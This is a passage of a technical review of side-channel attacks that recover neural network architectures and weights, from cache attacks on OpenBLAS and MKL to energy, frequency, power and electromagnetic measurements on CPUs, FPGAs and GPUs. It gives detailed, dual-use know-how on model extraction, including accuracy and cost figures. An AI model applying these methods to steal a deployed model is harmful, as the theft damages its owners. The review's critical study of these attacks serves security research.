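Intel makes its Math Kernel Library (MKL) freely available but does not publish the source code. Yan and colleagues analysed the compiled program and found that it calls two copying routines and a multiplication routine in the same nested order as OpenBLAS. To find the block sizes, they multiplied larger and larger matrices on their own copy and noted when the number of blocks went up by one. The block size is the increase in matrix size between two such steps. The attack then works as it does on OpenBLAS.

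MKL handles small matrices differently. It uses a single loop along the largest of the three dimensions and does not copy anything into buffers. The attacker can estimate the largest dimension by counting the passes through this loop, but the time each pass takes reveals only the product of the other two. A product of 32,768, for example, could mean 64 × 512 or 128 × 256. The rules about neighbouring layers exclude some of these combinations, but not all.

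Prime+Probe gave no useful information about this single loop. Prime+Probe traces contain false signals that can last for several measurements in a row. The attacker normally removes them by keeping only bursts of activity that are long enough and come at regular intervals, as calls to a copying routine do, but MKL makes no such calls for small matrices.

### How many architectures remain

The table gives the number of candidate architectures before and after the attack, from the peer-reviewed version.

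| Attack and library | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.4 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

For the first row, Yan and colleagues allow 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter widths, which makes 352 options for each convolution. VGG-16 has five distinct kinds of convolution, so there are 352^5, or 5.4 × 10^12, possible combinations. The preprint gave the higher figure of more than 10^35 because it counted all 16 layers of the network separately. The attack left 16 candidates in both versions, so the reported reduction fell by a factor of more than 10^22 from the preprint to the later version.

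Those 16 candidates may differ only in whether they use pooling or a stride of 2. VGG-16 has four pooling layers between its five groups, and the attack cannot distinguish any of them from a stride of 2, which gives exactly 16 combinations. An attacker with access to shared memory could probably resolve the ambiguity by also monitoring the framework's pooling function, as DeepRecon does.

Switching to MKL makes Flush+Reload slightly less effective and Prime+Probe much less effective. With Prime+Probe, nearly all the uncertainty about ResNet-50 comes from its fourth module, where the matrices are small. Yan and colleagues report that without this module, 41,472 candidates would remain. Dividing the total number of candidates left after the attack by 41,472 gives about 1.4 × 10^11 for the fourth module alone, compared with 4.9 × 10^11 before the attack, so Prime+Probe did little to narrow the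 search for this module.

The attacker can test each remaining candidate only by training it, which costs money. Assuming two GPU days per network and about $3 an hour, Yan and colleagues estimate that trying every candidate on OpenBLAS would cost about $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50. For ResNet-50 on MKL, trying every candidate left by Flush+Reload would cost more than $884,000. At the same rates, trying the 1,936 candidates left by Prime+Probe for VGG-16 would cost about $279,000.

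The low counts also depend on assumptions that suit these two networks. The attacker assumes that the number of filters is a multiple of 64 and that the number of neurons in a fully connected layer is a power of two. The first assumption fails for ProxylessNAS-CPU, which has a layer with 144 channels. Cache Telepathy could measure that number quite well but would then round it to 128. Without this assumption, more candidates would remain for VGG and ResNet as well.

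### One library under two frameworks, two libraries under one

Yan and colleagues ran both networks on the same machine in Keras, a programming interface, with an early framework called Theano doing the computation. They changed only the linear algebra library. Prime+Probe left 16 candidates for VGG-16 on OpenBLAS and 1,936 on MKL, which is good evidence that a single framework can leak different amounts depending on the library underneath it.

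There is an argument but no experiment for the opposite case, in which two frameworks use the same library. The library receives two matrices and their dimensions, and goes through the same blocks in the same order whichever program calls it. On this basis, Yan and colleagues wrote that their analysis applies to almost all public frameworks, including TensorFlow, Caffe and MXNet, but they did not run the attack on any of these.

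The argument holds only if both frameworks pass the same multiplication to the library, and they may not. PyTorch 1.2.0 splits a depthwise convolution into a separate small multiplication for each channel, while another framework might use a dedicated routine without any matrices. One framework might use single precision and another double, which changes the block sizes. The frameworks may also do different work between multiplications, so the attacker would have to relearn the normal gap between them before searching for shortcuts.

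Yan and colleagues also ran each network on a single thread. According to PyTorch's *CPU threading and TorchScript inference*, PyTorch can split one convolution or one GEMM call across several threads, which work on different parts of the matrices at the same time. An attacker who read the resulting trace as the work of one thread could count the wrong number of blocks, a case Yan and colleagues did not test.

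Part of the leak in Cache Telepathy is common to any framework that turns a convolution into one large matrix multiplication, because the dimensions of the matrices contain the hyperparameters. The library determines whether an attacker can read those dimensions, and how precisely. Removing the blocks would be difficult, since every fast library uses them and multiplication without them makes very poor use of the caches.

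### The libraries that PyTorch and TensorFlow use now

On x86 processors, both frameworks now rely heavily on oneDNN, Intel's neural network library. It used to be called MKL-DNN and is separate from MKL, a general linear algebra library.

PyTorch still uses the older name, and its *MKLDNN backend* (2026) gives settings for the library's matrix multiplications, convolutions and recurrent layers, and a switch that turns the whole back end off. PyTorch also needs a general linear algebra library, which has been MKL in the official x86 packages. A printout in the forum thread *Linux wheels built with MKL DNN?* lists MKL for version 1.11, and PyTorch's package description still includes it. An attacker would have to find out which of the two libraries handles a particular layer.

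Some users get PyTorch from Anaconda, a software distributor, instead of installing the official package. Anaconda offers PyTorch 2.10.0 for Linux and Windows in two builds, one with OpenBLAS and one with MKL. Two users can therefore have the same version on the same operating system but different linear algebra libraries, so an attacker who knows only the framework's version does not know which block sizes to expect.

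The library can even change between runs of the same network. On Amazon's Arm-based Graviton processors, PyTorch by default sends large layers to oneDNN, which uses routines from the Arm Compute Library. Nadampalli's *(Beta) PyTorch Inference Performance Tuning on AWS Graviton Processors* shows how to send smaller multiplications to OpenBLAS instead by raising a size threshold. With the threshold at 64, a batch of 256 inputs goes to oneDNN and a batch of 32 goes to OpenBLAS. This change halved the running time for the batch of 32, from 4.1 to 2.0 seconds, so the owner has a good reason to make it. It would also move the computation to a library from which Cache Telepathy can read matrix sizes.

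TensorFlow's official x86 packages have used oneDNN as the default library since version 2.9, released in 2022, according to Intel's *Guide to TensorFlow Runtime Optimizations for CPU*. Intel specified in its announcement of that version that this applies to Linux packages and to processors with special instructions for neural networks, which include its own server chips from the second generation of Xeon Scalable onward.

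Elsewhere, TensorFlow mostly uses Eigen. TensorFlow's *Enable oneDNN ops* (2021) describes most of the framework's standard CPU routines as written with it. The compiler builds Eigen's templates into the program that uses them, so the multiplication code ends up inside TensorFlow's own files. An attacker would have to find it there, and might have to do so again for each new release.

Neither framework normally uses OpenBLAS, the library on which Cache Telepathy worked best, to compute convolutions on x86 processors. The published figures for OpenBLAS are therefore not a good guide to how much a default installation leaks today.

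### Convolutions without one large multiplication

oneDNN can also compute a convolution without first building a matrix of patches. This is called *direct convolution*, and in its simplest form it consists of six nested loops: over output channels, output rows, output columns, input channels, filter rows and filter columns. Liu and colleagues print an example of such a routine. For the convolution with 128 filters, the loops would run 128, 112, 112, 64, 3 and 3 times.

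The processor performs about 925 million multiplications either way, but direct convolution makes no GEMM call to watch, and 576 never appears as a matrix dimension. An attacker who could count the iterations of each loop would learn more than they could from the matrix sizes, because they would get the number of input channels, the filter height and the filter width separately. They could then tell a 2 × 4 filter from a 1 × 8 one. But developers split and reorder the loops for speed, and deep learning compilers do this automatically, so the attacker would have to work out a new relationship between the trace and the layer.

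Winograd's method keeps the matrix multiplications but changes their dimensions. A common version for 3 × 3 filters computes a 2 × 2 block of outputs from a 4 × 4 patch of inputs. The plain method needs 4 × 9 = 36 multiplications per input channel to do this. Winograd's method first converts the patch and the filter into two 4 × 4 grids, using almost only additions. It then multiplies the grids position by position, which takes 16 multiplications, and converts the result into the four outputs.

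Summing over the input channels turns each of the 16 positions into a separate matrix multiplication. In the example, the output contains 56 × 56 = 3,136 squares of 2 × 2, so the software multiplies a 128 × 64 matrix by a 64 × 3,136 matrix for each position. This takes 411 million scalar multiplications in total instead of 925 million.

An attacker who expected the ordinary method would misread this trace. The shared dimension is now 64, so the formula for the filter width gives √(64/64) = 1 instead of 3. Cache Telepathy also treats a series of identical multiplications as a batch of inputs, so the 16 multiplications would look like 16 images. The attacker would conclude that the victim had run them through a layer with 1 × 1 filters and a 56 × 56 output.

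An attacker who knows that the software uses Winograd's method can still read the numbers of input channels and filters directly from the matrix dimensions, and the 16 repetitions are a clue to the filter width. In the preprint, Yan and colleagues claimed that Winograd's method and convolutions based on the Fourier transform are open to similar cache attacks, but they did not test this, and the corresponding passage of the 2020 version omits the claim. The claim is plausible for implementations that call an ordinary GEMM routine 16 times, but an implementation that combines the conversions and multiplications in one routine would need a separate attack.

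### The need for a known GEMM routine

Liu and colleagues later criticized Cache Telepathy for requiring the attacker to analyze the library beforehand. The attacker has to know which parts of the GEMM code to watch, in what order the library calls them and how large its blocks are. Both versions of the attack require this knowledge, since Prime+Probe also relies on the known sequence of calls to separate signal from noise.

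They also list shared memory among its requirements and write that even the Prime+Probe version needs shared GEMM functions. This overstates the requirement if it means that attacker and victim must share the same copy of the library in memory. Yan and colleagues chose Prime+Probe because it does not require such sharing, and on OpenBLAS it left as few candidates as Flush+Reload. The attacker does need the victim to run a GEMM routine that the attacker has already studied.

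This requirement is modest for a popular library. Yan and colleagues met it for MKL without the source code, and one analysis works against every victim that uses the same version and settings. The requirement becomes a serious obstacle when each victim runs different code, as with executables from a deep learning compiler, because analyzing one network's multiplication routine may reveal little about the next network's.

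## Attacks that need no analysis of the library's code (2019–2025)

An attacker who has a copy of the victim's software can run networks of known architecture on it, record the traces they leave and look for the closest match to the victim's trace. With enough recordings, the attacker can also train a classifier to turn a trace directly into a list of layers. Neither method requires the attacker to understand the software or to know the function names that DeepRecon monitors or the block sizes that Cache Telepathy relies on.

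Both methods still depend on the software, however. The recordings show how one version of the software runs each layer on one type of processor, so they may be no use against a victim who runs different software or uses a different processor.

### Matching cache traces in GANRED

Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava used direct matching in GANRED, a cache attack from 2020. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describe its main parts. The attacker records the victim's overall effect on the cache, without knowing which functions cause it, and builds a second network meant to leave the same trace. The root-mean-square error measures how far apart the two traces are. For a victim's trace v and an attacker's trace a, each with T measurements, it is

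√( ((a₁ − v₁)² + … + (a_T − v_T)²) / T )

The result is zero only if the traces are identical.

The attacker rebuilds the network one layer at a time:

1. The attacker draws up a list of candidate layers, such as pooling layers and convolutions of various sizes.
2. The attacker runs each candidate as the first layer and compares its cache trace with the start of the victim's.
3. The attacker keeps the best match, tries each candidate as the second layer, and continues until the new network accounts for the whole trace.

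This works because the early part of a trace depends only on the early layers. It also keeps the number of tests manageable. Yan and colleagues counted 352 possible settings per convolution, so an attacker who could determine the settings for VGG-16's five distinct kinds of convolution one after another would need only 5 × 352 = 1,760 tests, instead of 352^5.

GANRED is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates examples, such as images, and a second learns to tell them from real ones. In GANRED, the attacker's network replaces the generator and the fixed error formula replaces the second network.

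Liu, Zuzak and colleagues report that GANRED recovered the exact structures of the image networks AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19. It may do better than Cache Telepathy on VGG-16 because pooling affects the cache even though it involves no matrix multiplication. All four networks are simple chains. A network with shortcuts would be harder to recover because the attacker would also have to test which earlier output each addition uses.

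GANRED removes the need to study the library's code. The survey presents it as an advance over attacks that need a shared library, but Prime+Probe had already removed that need.

GANRED can find only layers on the attacker's predefined list. If the list goes from 128 filters straight to 256, the attacker cannot recover a layer with 144, and choosing the wrong size may distort the comparison for later layers.

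The method also assumes that the same operator, with the same sizes, leaves a similar trace on both sides, which is reasonable if both run the same library on the same type of processor. If the victim uses MKL and the attacker uses OpenBLAS, the libraries divide the matrices differently, so the correct layer may not be the best match. The survey mentions no test with different software on each side. The assumption is even more doubtful for compiled models, because the compiler may generate different code for the same layer in different networks.

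### DeepTheft: energy readings instead of cache traces

In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recover architectures from the processor's estimates of the energy its cores and memory use. Software reads these estimates through the Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) interface.

Linux restricted the readings to administrators after researchers showed that the readings leak secrets. Gao and colleagues found that programs in Docker containers, a common way to isolate programs that share a machine, could still see them. They reported this to Docker in July 2023, and its team planned a fix. Some virtual machines on Amazon's cloud also had access, and on one of these the group recorded a trace similar in shape to one from their own computer. They give no accuracy figures for an attack there.

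The attacker gets only one reading per millisecond, during which the processor goes through millions of cycles. Gao and colleagues compensated by sending the victim batches of 64 to 256 images, which made the average layer last 1,024 readings, or about a second. If the time fell in proportion to the batch size, a layer that took a second for 128 images would take about 8 milliseconds for one image, and many shorter layers would finish between two readings. Gao and colleagues say that a single query is enough, but they mean a single large batch, which not every service accepts.

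#### From readings to layers

The first classifier assigns a layer type to every reading, and consecutive readings with the same type count as one layer. Ordinary training, which weights every reading equally, worked poorly. In one trace, a single convolution took up more than half of the readings, while a fully connected layer had only one or two. A classifier could ignore fully connected layers and still label nearly every reading correctly.

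Gao and colleagues therefore added a second penalty to the training. To compute it, they average the probability that the classifier gives to the correct type across each layer's readings, multiply these averages together, and take the negative logarithm. Suppose a network has a convolution with 100 readings and a fully connected layer with two. A classifier that averages 0.99 on the convolution and 0.01 on the fully connected layer has a penalty of −ln(0.99 × 0.01) = 4.6, compared with 0.2 for one that averages 0.9 on both.

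With 500 training architectures, this second penalty raised the accuracy of the recovered layer sequence from 84% to 96%. A classifier of the type used in an earlier attack on GPU emissions reached only 54% on the same data.

#### From layers to sizes

Other classifiers choose the filter width, the stride and the pooling settings from short lists of common values. The number of filters can take too many values for this, so Gao and colleagues estimate how much arithmetic the layer needs and work backwards. A convolution takes

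batch size × input channels × (filter width)² × filters × output height × output width

multiplications. By this point, the attacker knows everything except the number of filters.

For a batch of 128 images, each filter in the VGG convolution with 64 input channels, 3 × 3 filters and output channels of 112 × 112 requires 128 × 576 × 12,544, or about 925 million, multiplications. If the attacker estimates 110 billion multiplications for the whole layer, it should have about 119 filters. The attacker rounds this to a power of two and gets 128, which is correct. Any estimate between about 84 and 167 billion would round to the same number.

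As with Cache Telepathy, rounding prevents the attack from finding unusual sizes, such as the 144 channels in ProxylessNAS-CPU. DeepTheft also assumes that the network has no depthwise convolutions and that the filter width determines the padding. These rules fit VGG and ResNet but do not fit many machine-designed networks.

#### Results and changes of conditions

Gao and colleagues trained the classifiers on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures and tested them on 5,760 traces from 1,152 others. The networks were either variants of VGG and ResNet or randomly generated. They had 2 to 152 layers, and all ran on PyTorch 1.10.1. The table gives the accuracy of the layer sequence, which is 100% minus the error rate based on edit distance.

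| Conditions | Layer-sequence accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same type of processor for training and attack | 99.75% |
| Processor frequency instead of energy, after retraining | 99.04% |
| A web server running on the same machine (100 random networks) | 94.77%, compared with 98.13% without it |
| Heavy memory load on the same machine | 46.71% |
| A different Intel processor, without retraining | 59.83% |
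| The different processor, after training on 100 more architectures | 97.55% |

About 99% of the filter counts were correct. A mistake in one layer can carry over to the next, because the formula uses each layer's filter count as the next layer's number of input channels.

Much of what the classifiers learned was specific to one processor, but a small amount of new data corrected most of the errors. Gao and colleagues call their learning method general because it also works on frequency readings. They showed this by recording another 55,760 traces over two weeks and retraining the classifiers, but they did not try a second framework.

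Retraining might be enough to move the attack from PyTorch to TensorFlow. Gao and colleagues labeled their training traces with PyTorch's profiler, a tool that records when each layer starts and ends, and they note that TensorFlow has one too. But a different back-end library could change the relationship between energy and layer size. If it used Winograd's method, for example, some convolutions would need fewer multiplications than the formula predicts.

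TensorFlow Lite could be a bigger problem for DeepTheft because it runs the activation function inside the convolution routine. DeepTheft relies on neighbouring layers having different types, which holds in PyTorch because a ReLU or a normalization step separates one convolution from the next. In a VGG network on TensorFlow Lite, two convolutions in a row would probably look like one long layer. The attacker would then have to change how DeepTheft separates layers as well as retrain it.

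Energy readings can reveal a network's weights as well as its architecture. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes another attack that uses RAPL, which recovers the patterns of active and inactive ReLUs in a network inside an SGX enclave and then uses those patterns to recover the weights.

### Identifying networks by processor frequency

Processors save power by lowering their clock frequency when their workload is light, a technique called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). In *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (2023), Malan, Peluso and colleagues used the current frequency to identify networks on two ARM processors, the Cortex-A72 in a Raspberry Pi 4 and the Cortex-A57 in an NVIDIA Jetson TX2. Any program on the Linux systems they studied could read this frequency.

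If the attacker sends one query right after another, the processor stays at full speed whichever network it is running. Malan and colleagues therefore pause after each answer. On the A57 at full speed, the smallest network in their test takes 3.6 milliseconds per image and the largest takes 89. With a 30-millisecond pause, the smallest would keep the processor busy about 11% of the time and the largest about 75%. The operating system would then tend to set a lower frequency for the smaller network. The attack runs four ten-second tests with increasingly long pauses and feeds the frequency readings to a classifier.

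The attacker needs to send queries and run a program on the victim's device that records the frequency. Malan and colleagues assume that the victim uses one of 12 known image networks, all in TensorFlow Lite's format. The classifier identified the network correctly 98.7% of the time on the A72 and 92.4% on the A57, averaged over the operating system's policies for setting the frequency. Its accuracy on the A57 ranged from 83.5% to 99.2% depending on the policy. The table shows the pairs of networks that it tended to confuse on the A57.

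| Networks | Layers | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1-0.50 and MobileNet-V3-small | 28 and 54 | 7.4 and 8.1 ms |
| MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-lite0 | 53 and 50 | 17.9 and 16.5 ms |
| MobileNet-V1-1.0 and MobileNet-V3-large | 28 and 64 | 21.0 and 20.3 ms |
| EfficientNet-lite3 and EfficientNet-lite4 | 74 and 92 | 51.5 and 89.0 ms |

In each of the first three pairs, the two networks take similar times to run, although in two of these pairs they differ greatly in their number of layers. This suggests that the attack mostly measures total running time and reveals little about individual layers. The classifier confused the last pair only under a policy that raises the processor's frequency quickly and lowers it slowly, so both networks may have kept the processor near full speed.

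DeepTheft recovered whole layer sequences from frequency readings because it used large batches, which made each layer run much longer. Malan and colleagues took a reading every 10 milliseconds, and the smallest network finished running in less time than that.

The running time depends on the software as well as the network. A different runtime or number of threads could make two networks easier or harder to tell apart. Malan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each processor and frequency policy, seven in all, but did not test a second runtime. An attacker would probably have to retrain all seven for another runtime, and they might then confuse different pairs of networks.

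### Physical measurements on microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a small, cheap processor used in devices such as sensors and household appliances. An attacker with physical access can measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions in much finer detail than RAPL provides. Microcontrollers also do little in parallel, so the steps of a calculation appear one after another in the trace.

*CSI Neural Network* describes how to use these measurements on networks with only fully connected layers. The processor carries out the same steps for every neuron, so the measurements contain a repeating pattern. The attacker can use this pattern to work out the number of neurons and layers.

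The attacker identifies the activation function from its timing. ReLU only compares a number with zero, while sigmoid, tanh and softmax involve exponentials and divisions. The code for these operations often takes different branches for different inputs, so the running time varies with the input in a way that depends on the function.

In *SoK*, a systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) point out that sigmoid and tanh take similar times to compute, which makes them hard to tell apart by timing. They cite a later study that distinguished the two by power consumption.

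To find a weight, the attacker guesses a value, predicts how the power should vary as the processor multiplies that value by known inputs, and checks the prediction against many measurements. *CSI Neural Network* reports a precision of up to 0.01 for the unknown number in a multiplication. Once the attacker knows one layer's weights, they can calculate the inputs to the next layer and repeat the process.

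The attack worked on two types of microcontroller, but this does not show that it would work on other software. The repeating pattern follows from the network if the program calculates one neuron at a time, but the timing of the activation function depends on the program's mathematical routines. A program that looked up sigmoid and tanh values in two tables of the same size could take the same time for both. The attacker would then have to rely on another difference, such as power consumption.

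Developers can put a network on a microcontroller with several tools, including TensorFlow Lite Micro, NNoM and X-CUBE-AI, and the resulting programs may use different routines. Horváth and colleagues list 16 physical attacks that recover an architecture or identify it from a known list. Their table gives the type of network and hardware for each attack but not the software, so readers cannot tell from it which attacks would still work with a different tool.

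### What parallel hardware hides

Six of the 16 attacks target FPGAs, chips whose circuits a developer can reconfigure for a particular task. An FPGA runs the network on a purpose-built circuit called an accelerator. Much like operator implementations in a framework, the accelerator's design determines how the hardware divides up each layer and which parts it calculates at the same time.

Horváth and colleagues say that counting layers in the trace, which works on simple processors, is often impossible on FPGAs and GPUs because so much happens in parallel. Attackers therefore rely more on assumptions about what networks usually look like. One attack on an FPGA identifies the layer types by inspecting the trace, then uses typical designs to find the remaining hyperparameters. It assumes that every convolution has the same filter size. According to Horváth and colleagues, all 16 attacks assume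 that the network follows a common design and has square filters. Most also assume a stride of 1 or 2.

They tested the assumption about square filters on a commercial accelerator running on a Xilinx FPGA board. On a 224 × 224 greyscale image, a 1 × 4 filter and a 2 × 2 filter produced very similar electromagnetic traces, with only a slight difference in timing, because they need almost the same number of multiplications. With a stride of 1 and no padding, the 1 × 4 filter fits in 224 × 221 positions and the 2 × 2 filter in 223 × 223. Each position takes four multiplications, so the totals are 198,016 and 198,916, a difference of less than half a percent. An attacker who considered only square filters would probably mistake the 1 × 4 filter for a 2 × 2 one.

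Filters of 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 on a 28 × 28 image both need 7,800 multiplications, yet their traces were distinguishable. The difference must therefore come from how the accelerator handles rows and columns. An attacker could exploit this difference by recording traces of both filters on an identical accelerator, but another design might show a different one or none at all.

Other design choices can change the trace even when the network stays the same. A developer who has too few circuits to calculate a whole layer at once can reuse them several times, a technique called folding. More folding makes the same layer take longer, so an attacker who does not know how much folding was used could mistake a small layer for a large one. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 attack that recovers the folding settings from power measurements. Another FPGA attack, on an encrypted accelerator, recovers the hardware's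 design and the network's layers. Both attacks reveal details of the implementation as well as the network, much as Cache Telepathy's attacker had to learn how a library divides matrices.

The data that an accelerator exchanges with external memory depends less on these details. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues describe an attack that uses only the memory addresses and whether the accelerator reads or writes them, so it works even if the data is encrypted. Addresses that the accelerator only reads hold weights. Those that it first writes and later reads hold one layer's output, which is also another layer's input, so they show how the layers connect. The address ranges give the sizes of the weights and outputs.

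Several filter widths and strides can still fit these sizes. The attacker rules some out by their running time, which is proportional to the number of multiplications, then trains the remaining candidates briefly and discards those with low accuracy. According to *CSI Neural Network*, the original experiments recovered AlexNet and SqueezeNet, another image network, but the researchers had to add a hidden monitoring circuit to the hardware.

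Any accelerator that cannot hold a whole network on the chip has to fetch weights from external memory, whichever framework produced the network. An attacker is less certain to see the layer boundaries, because if the accelerator computes two layers together and never writes the first layer's output to external memory, the two may look like one.

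## Reading architectures from GPU activity (2019–2026)

Large networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations at once. A framework on the CPU prepares the work and sends the GPU a series of short programs called *kernels*. (Some papers also call a convolution's filter a kernel.) An attacker who measures how long each kernel runs and how much data it moves can try to infer which layers the kernels belong to.

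### How one layer becomes several kernels

Frameworks take many of their kernels from the GPU manufacturer's library. On NVIDIA GPUs, which all the attacks below target, this library is usually cuDNN. To run a convolution, the framework passes the layer's sizes to cuDNN, which launches the kernels that compute the layer.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, report that cuDNN can use seven algorithms for a convolution, including Winograd's method and the Fourier transform. The software selects one while the network runs. Some algorithms need more than ten kernels for a single convolution, and a typical network needs between 65 and 1,500 kernels in all, so an attacker can't determine the number of layers by counting kernels.

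The choice of convolution algorithm can reveal a layer's filter size. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) includes part of a profile of GoogLeNet, an image network, running ten times in PyTorch. A general convolution kernel ran 370 times and a Winograd kernel ran 190 times, or 37 and 19 times per run. PyTorch's GoogLeNet has 37 convolutions with 1 × 1 filters and 19 with 3 × 3 filters, so filter size probably determined the choice. An attacker who saw only the kernel names could then tell the two kinds of convolution apart. This might not work on another GPU or cuDNN version, where a different algorithm may be fastest for 3 × 3 filters.

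A runtime can change the kernels further. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA's TensorRT prepares a network by merging some layers, timing alternative implementations and keeping the fastest. The same network can therefore produce different lists of kernels in PyTorch and TensorRT.

### DeepSniffer

Hu and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of their attack in 2020 under the name DeepSniffer. The attacker has physical access to one device. They tap the link between the CPU and the GPU to see when each kernel starts and ends, and the link between the GPU and its memory to see which addresses the GPU reads and writes. These addresses are visible even if the data is encrypted. An attacker who recovers the network from one device can use the result against every other device that runs the same network.

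In their experiments, Hu and colleagues measured the same quantities with nvprof, NVIDIA's profiling tool, instead of tapping these connections, so their results don't include any errors that a real probe would make.

#### From kernels to layers

The attack describes each kernel by six features:

- how long it runs
- how much data it reads
- how much data it writes
- the ratio of data read to data written
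- the ratio between what the previous kernel wrote and what this one writes
- how far back in the sequence the attacker has to go to find the kernels whose results it reads

These features do not always identify the layer. For example, a normalization step and a ReLU both produce as much data as they take in, and some kernels from convolutions resemble them. A classifier that looked at each kernel separately got about 30% of them wrong.

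Hu and colleagues improved on this with a method from speech recognition. A listener can often guess a misheard word from the rest of the sentence, and a layer can similarly be guessed from the layers around it, because designers usually put a normalization or an activation after a convolution. The attack uses a recurrent network to process the kernels in order and estimate the probability of every layer type for each kernel, taking earlier kernels into account. A decoder then finds the most probable sequence of layers and can assign several kernels to one layer. For example, it could turn three convolution kernels, a normalization kernel and a ReLU kernel into "convolution, normalization, ReLU".

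Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks to train the classifier, using common patterns such as a convolution followed by a ReLU and a pooling layer. The classifier could learn from these networks how PyTorch and cuDNN turn layers into kernels and which layers tend to follow one another. The table gives the edit distance between the recovered and true sequences, divided by the length of the true sequence.

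| Network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2.0% |
| VGG-19 | 1.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 4.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 6.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% |
| Inception | 11.7% |
| NASNet-large | 13.2% |

Hu and colleagues print a ResNet-34 reconstruction whose only mistakes are two extra ReLUs. Those two mistakes amount to 1.6% of the 124 layers, less than the 4.0% in the table, which may be an average over several runs.

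Knowing the typical order of layers helps the attack most on networks with branches. With this knowledge, its average error rose only from 6.5% on simple chains to 10.4% on more complex networks, compared with a rise from 18% to 50% without it. The attack could therefore do worse on a network with an unusual layer order, since the random networks used to train it also follow the typical order.

#### The noise test

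Hu and colleagues also added random errors to the amounts of data that each kernel read and wrote. The error rate on randomly generated networks was 8% with 5% noise, 9% with 10% noise and 16% with 30% noise. The classifier therefore tolerates imprecise measurements of data volume, but in this test the kernels' durations stayed exact and the attacker still knew where each kernel began and ended. On a real system, a second program on the same GPU could disturb both.

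#### From layers to a network

The attacker works out how the layers connect by looking for addresses that one layer writes and a later one reads, as in the earlier attack on an accelerator's external memory. An addition that reads results from two earlier layers reveals a shortcut connection.

The attacker gets the layer sizes from the ReLUs. More than 98% of a ReLU's reads miss the cache and go to memory, so the amount of data it reads from memory nearly equals the size of its input, which is also the output size of the previous layer. The attacker then looks for filter widths, strides and paddings that fit these sizes.

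Several combinations of layer sizes usually fit the observed GPU activity. In a complete attack on ResNet-18, Hu and colleagues missed one normalization step, added an extra ReLU and were left with more than one possible set of sizes. Images altered using the resulting copies still caused the original network to give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for images altered using other published ResNets.

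DeepSniffer depends on the software more when it identifies layers than when it finds the connections between them. Any program that stores one layer's output in memory for the next layer to read will reveal the connection between the two. DeepSniffer learns the relation between kernels and layers by training on PyTorch and cuDNN. Hu and colleagues write that the attacker need not know which software the victim runs, but they also say that the attacker learns this relation "under the same execution environment". An attacker who did not know the software would therefore have to guess what to train on.

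### Magnetic and electromagnetic signals

An attacker can also measure a GPU from outside. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. The magnetic field around the cable rises and falls with the current the GPU draws. The GPU finishes each step, such as a convolution or an activation, before it starts the next, and the short pause between steps appears as a sharp drop in the signal.

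The attacker sends one batch of images, typically 64 to 96, to keep the GPU busy enough for a clear signal. A recurrent network then labels each reading with a step type. Maia and colleagues report 96.8% accuracy on an NVIDIA Titan V, but convolutions made up 75% of the test readings and are among the easiest steps to recognize. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 for convolutions but only 0.65 for tanh, 0.59 for sigmoid and 0.50 for average pooling.

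The attack recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. The edit distance averaged 11.8% of the network's length over all 64, so it must have averaged about 31% for the other 24.

Other classifiers estimate the hyperparameters of each convolution, with an accuracy of 96% to 97%. These separate estimates can contradict each other, because one layer's output has to be the same size as the next layer's input. Maia and colleagues resolve the conflicts by searching for whole numbers that obey such rules and stay as close as possible to the estimates. For estimates x* and final values x, they minimize

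(x₁ − x₁*)² + (x₂ − x₂*)² + …

Suppose the estimates are 57 for one layer's output width and 55 for the next layer's input width. Changing both to 56 gives a sum of squared changes of 1 + 1 = 2, while changing only one to match the other gives 4, so the program sets both to 56. The procedure assumes that the layers form a line. The magnetic signal contains no memory addresses, so it does not show which earlier results an addition combines.

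In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues could make out individual layers in a radio signal recorded two metres from a GPU, behind a wall. The signal comes from the clock that drives the GPU's memory, and its strength varies as the GPU accesses that memory. GPUs vary the clock's frequency slightly to limit interference, which spreads the signal out and makes it harder to pick up. To recover the signal, the group learned the pattern of variation from their own GPU, reversed it and filtered out much of the noise.

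Liang and colleagues estimate filter widths, strides and numbers of filters from each layer's running time, considering only values common in published networks. Different combinations can take similar times. A convolution with 64 filters and a stride of 1 needs about as many multiplications as one with 256 filters and a stride of 2, because the larger stride produces a quarter as many output positions.

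Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021), in *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, measured electromagnetic emissions at close range from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for edge devices. They ran a simple image network in PyTorch and could count its layers by eye in the recorded signal. Fully connected layers took longer as the number of neurons rose from 30 to 100, but the measurements were too noisy to reveal a difference of one neuron. A GPU also computes many neurons at once, so adding a few may take no extra time.

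The activation functions took different times to process the same 4,704 values:

| Activation function | Shortest and longest time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 33–34 |
| Tanh | 34–37 |
| Sigmoid | 41–46 |
| Softmax | 123–127 |

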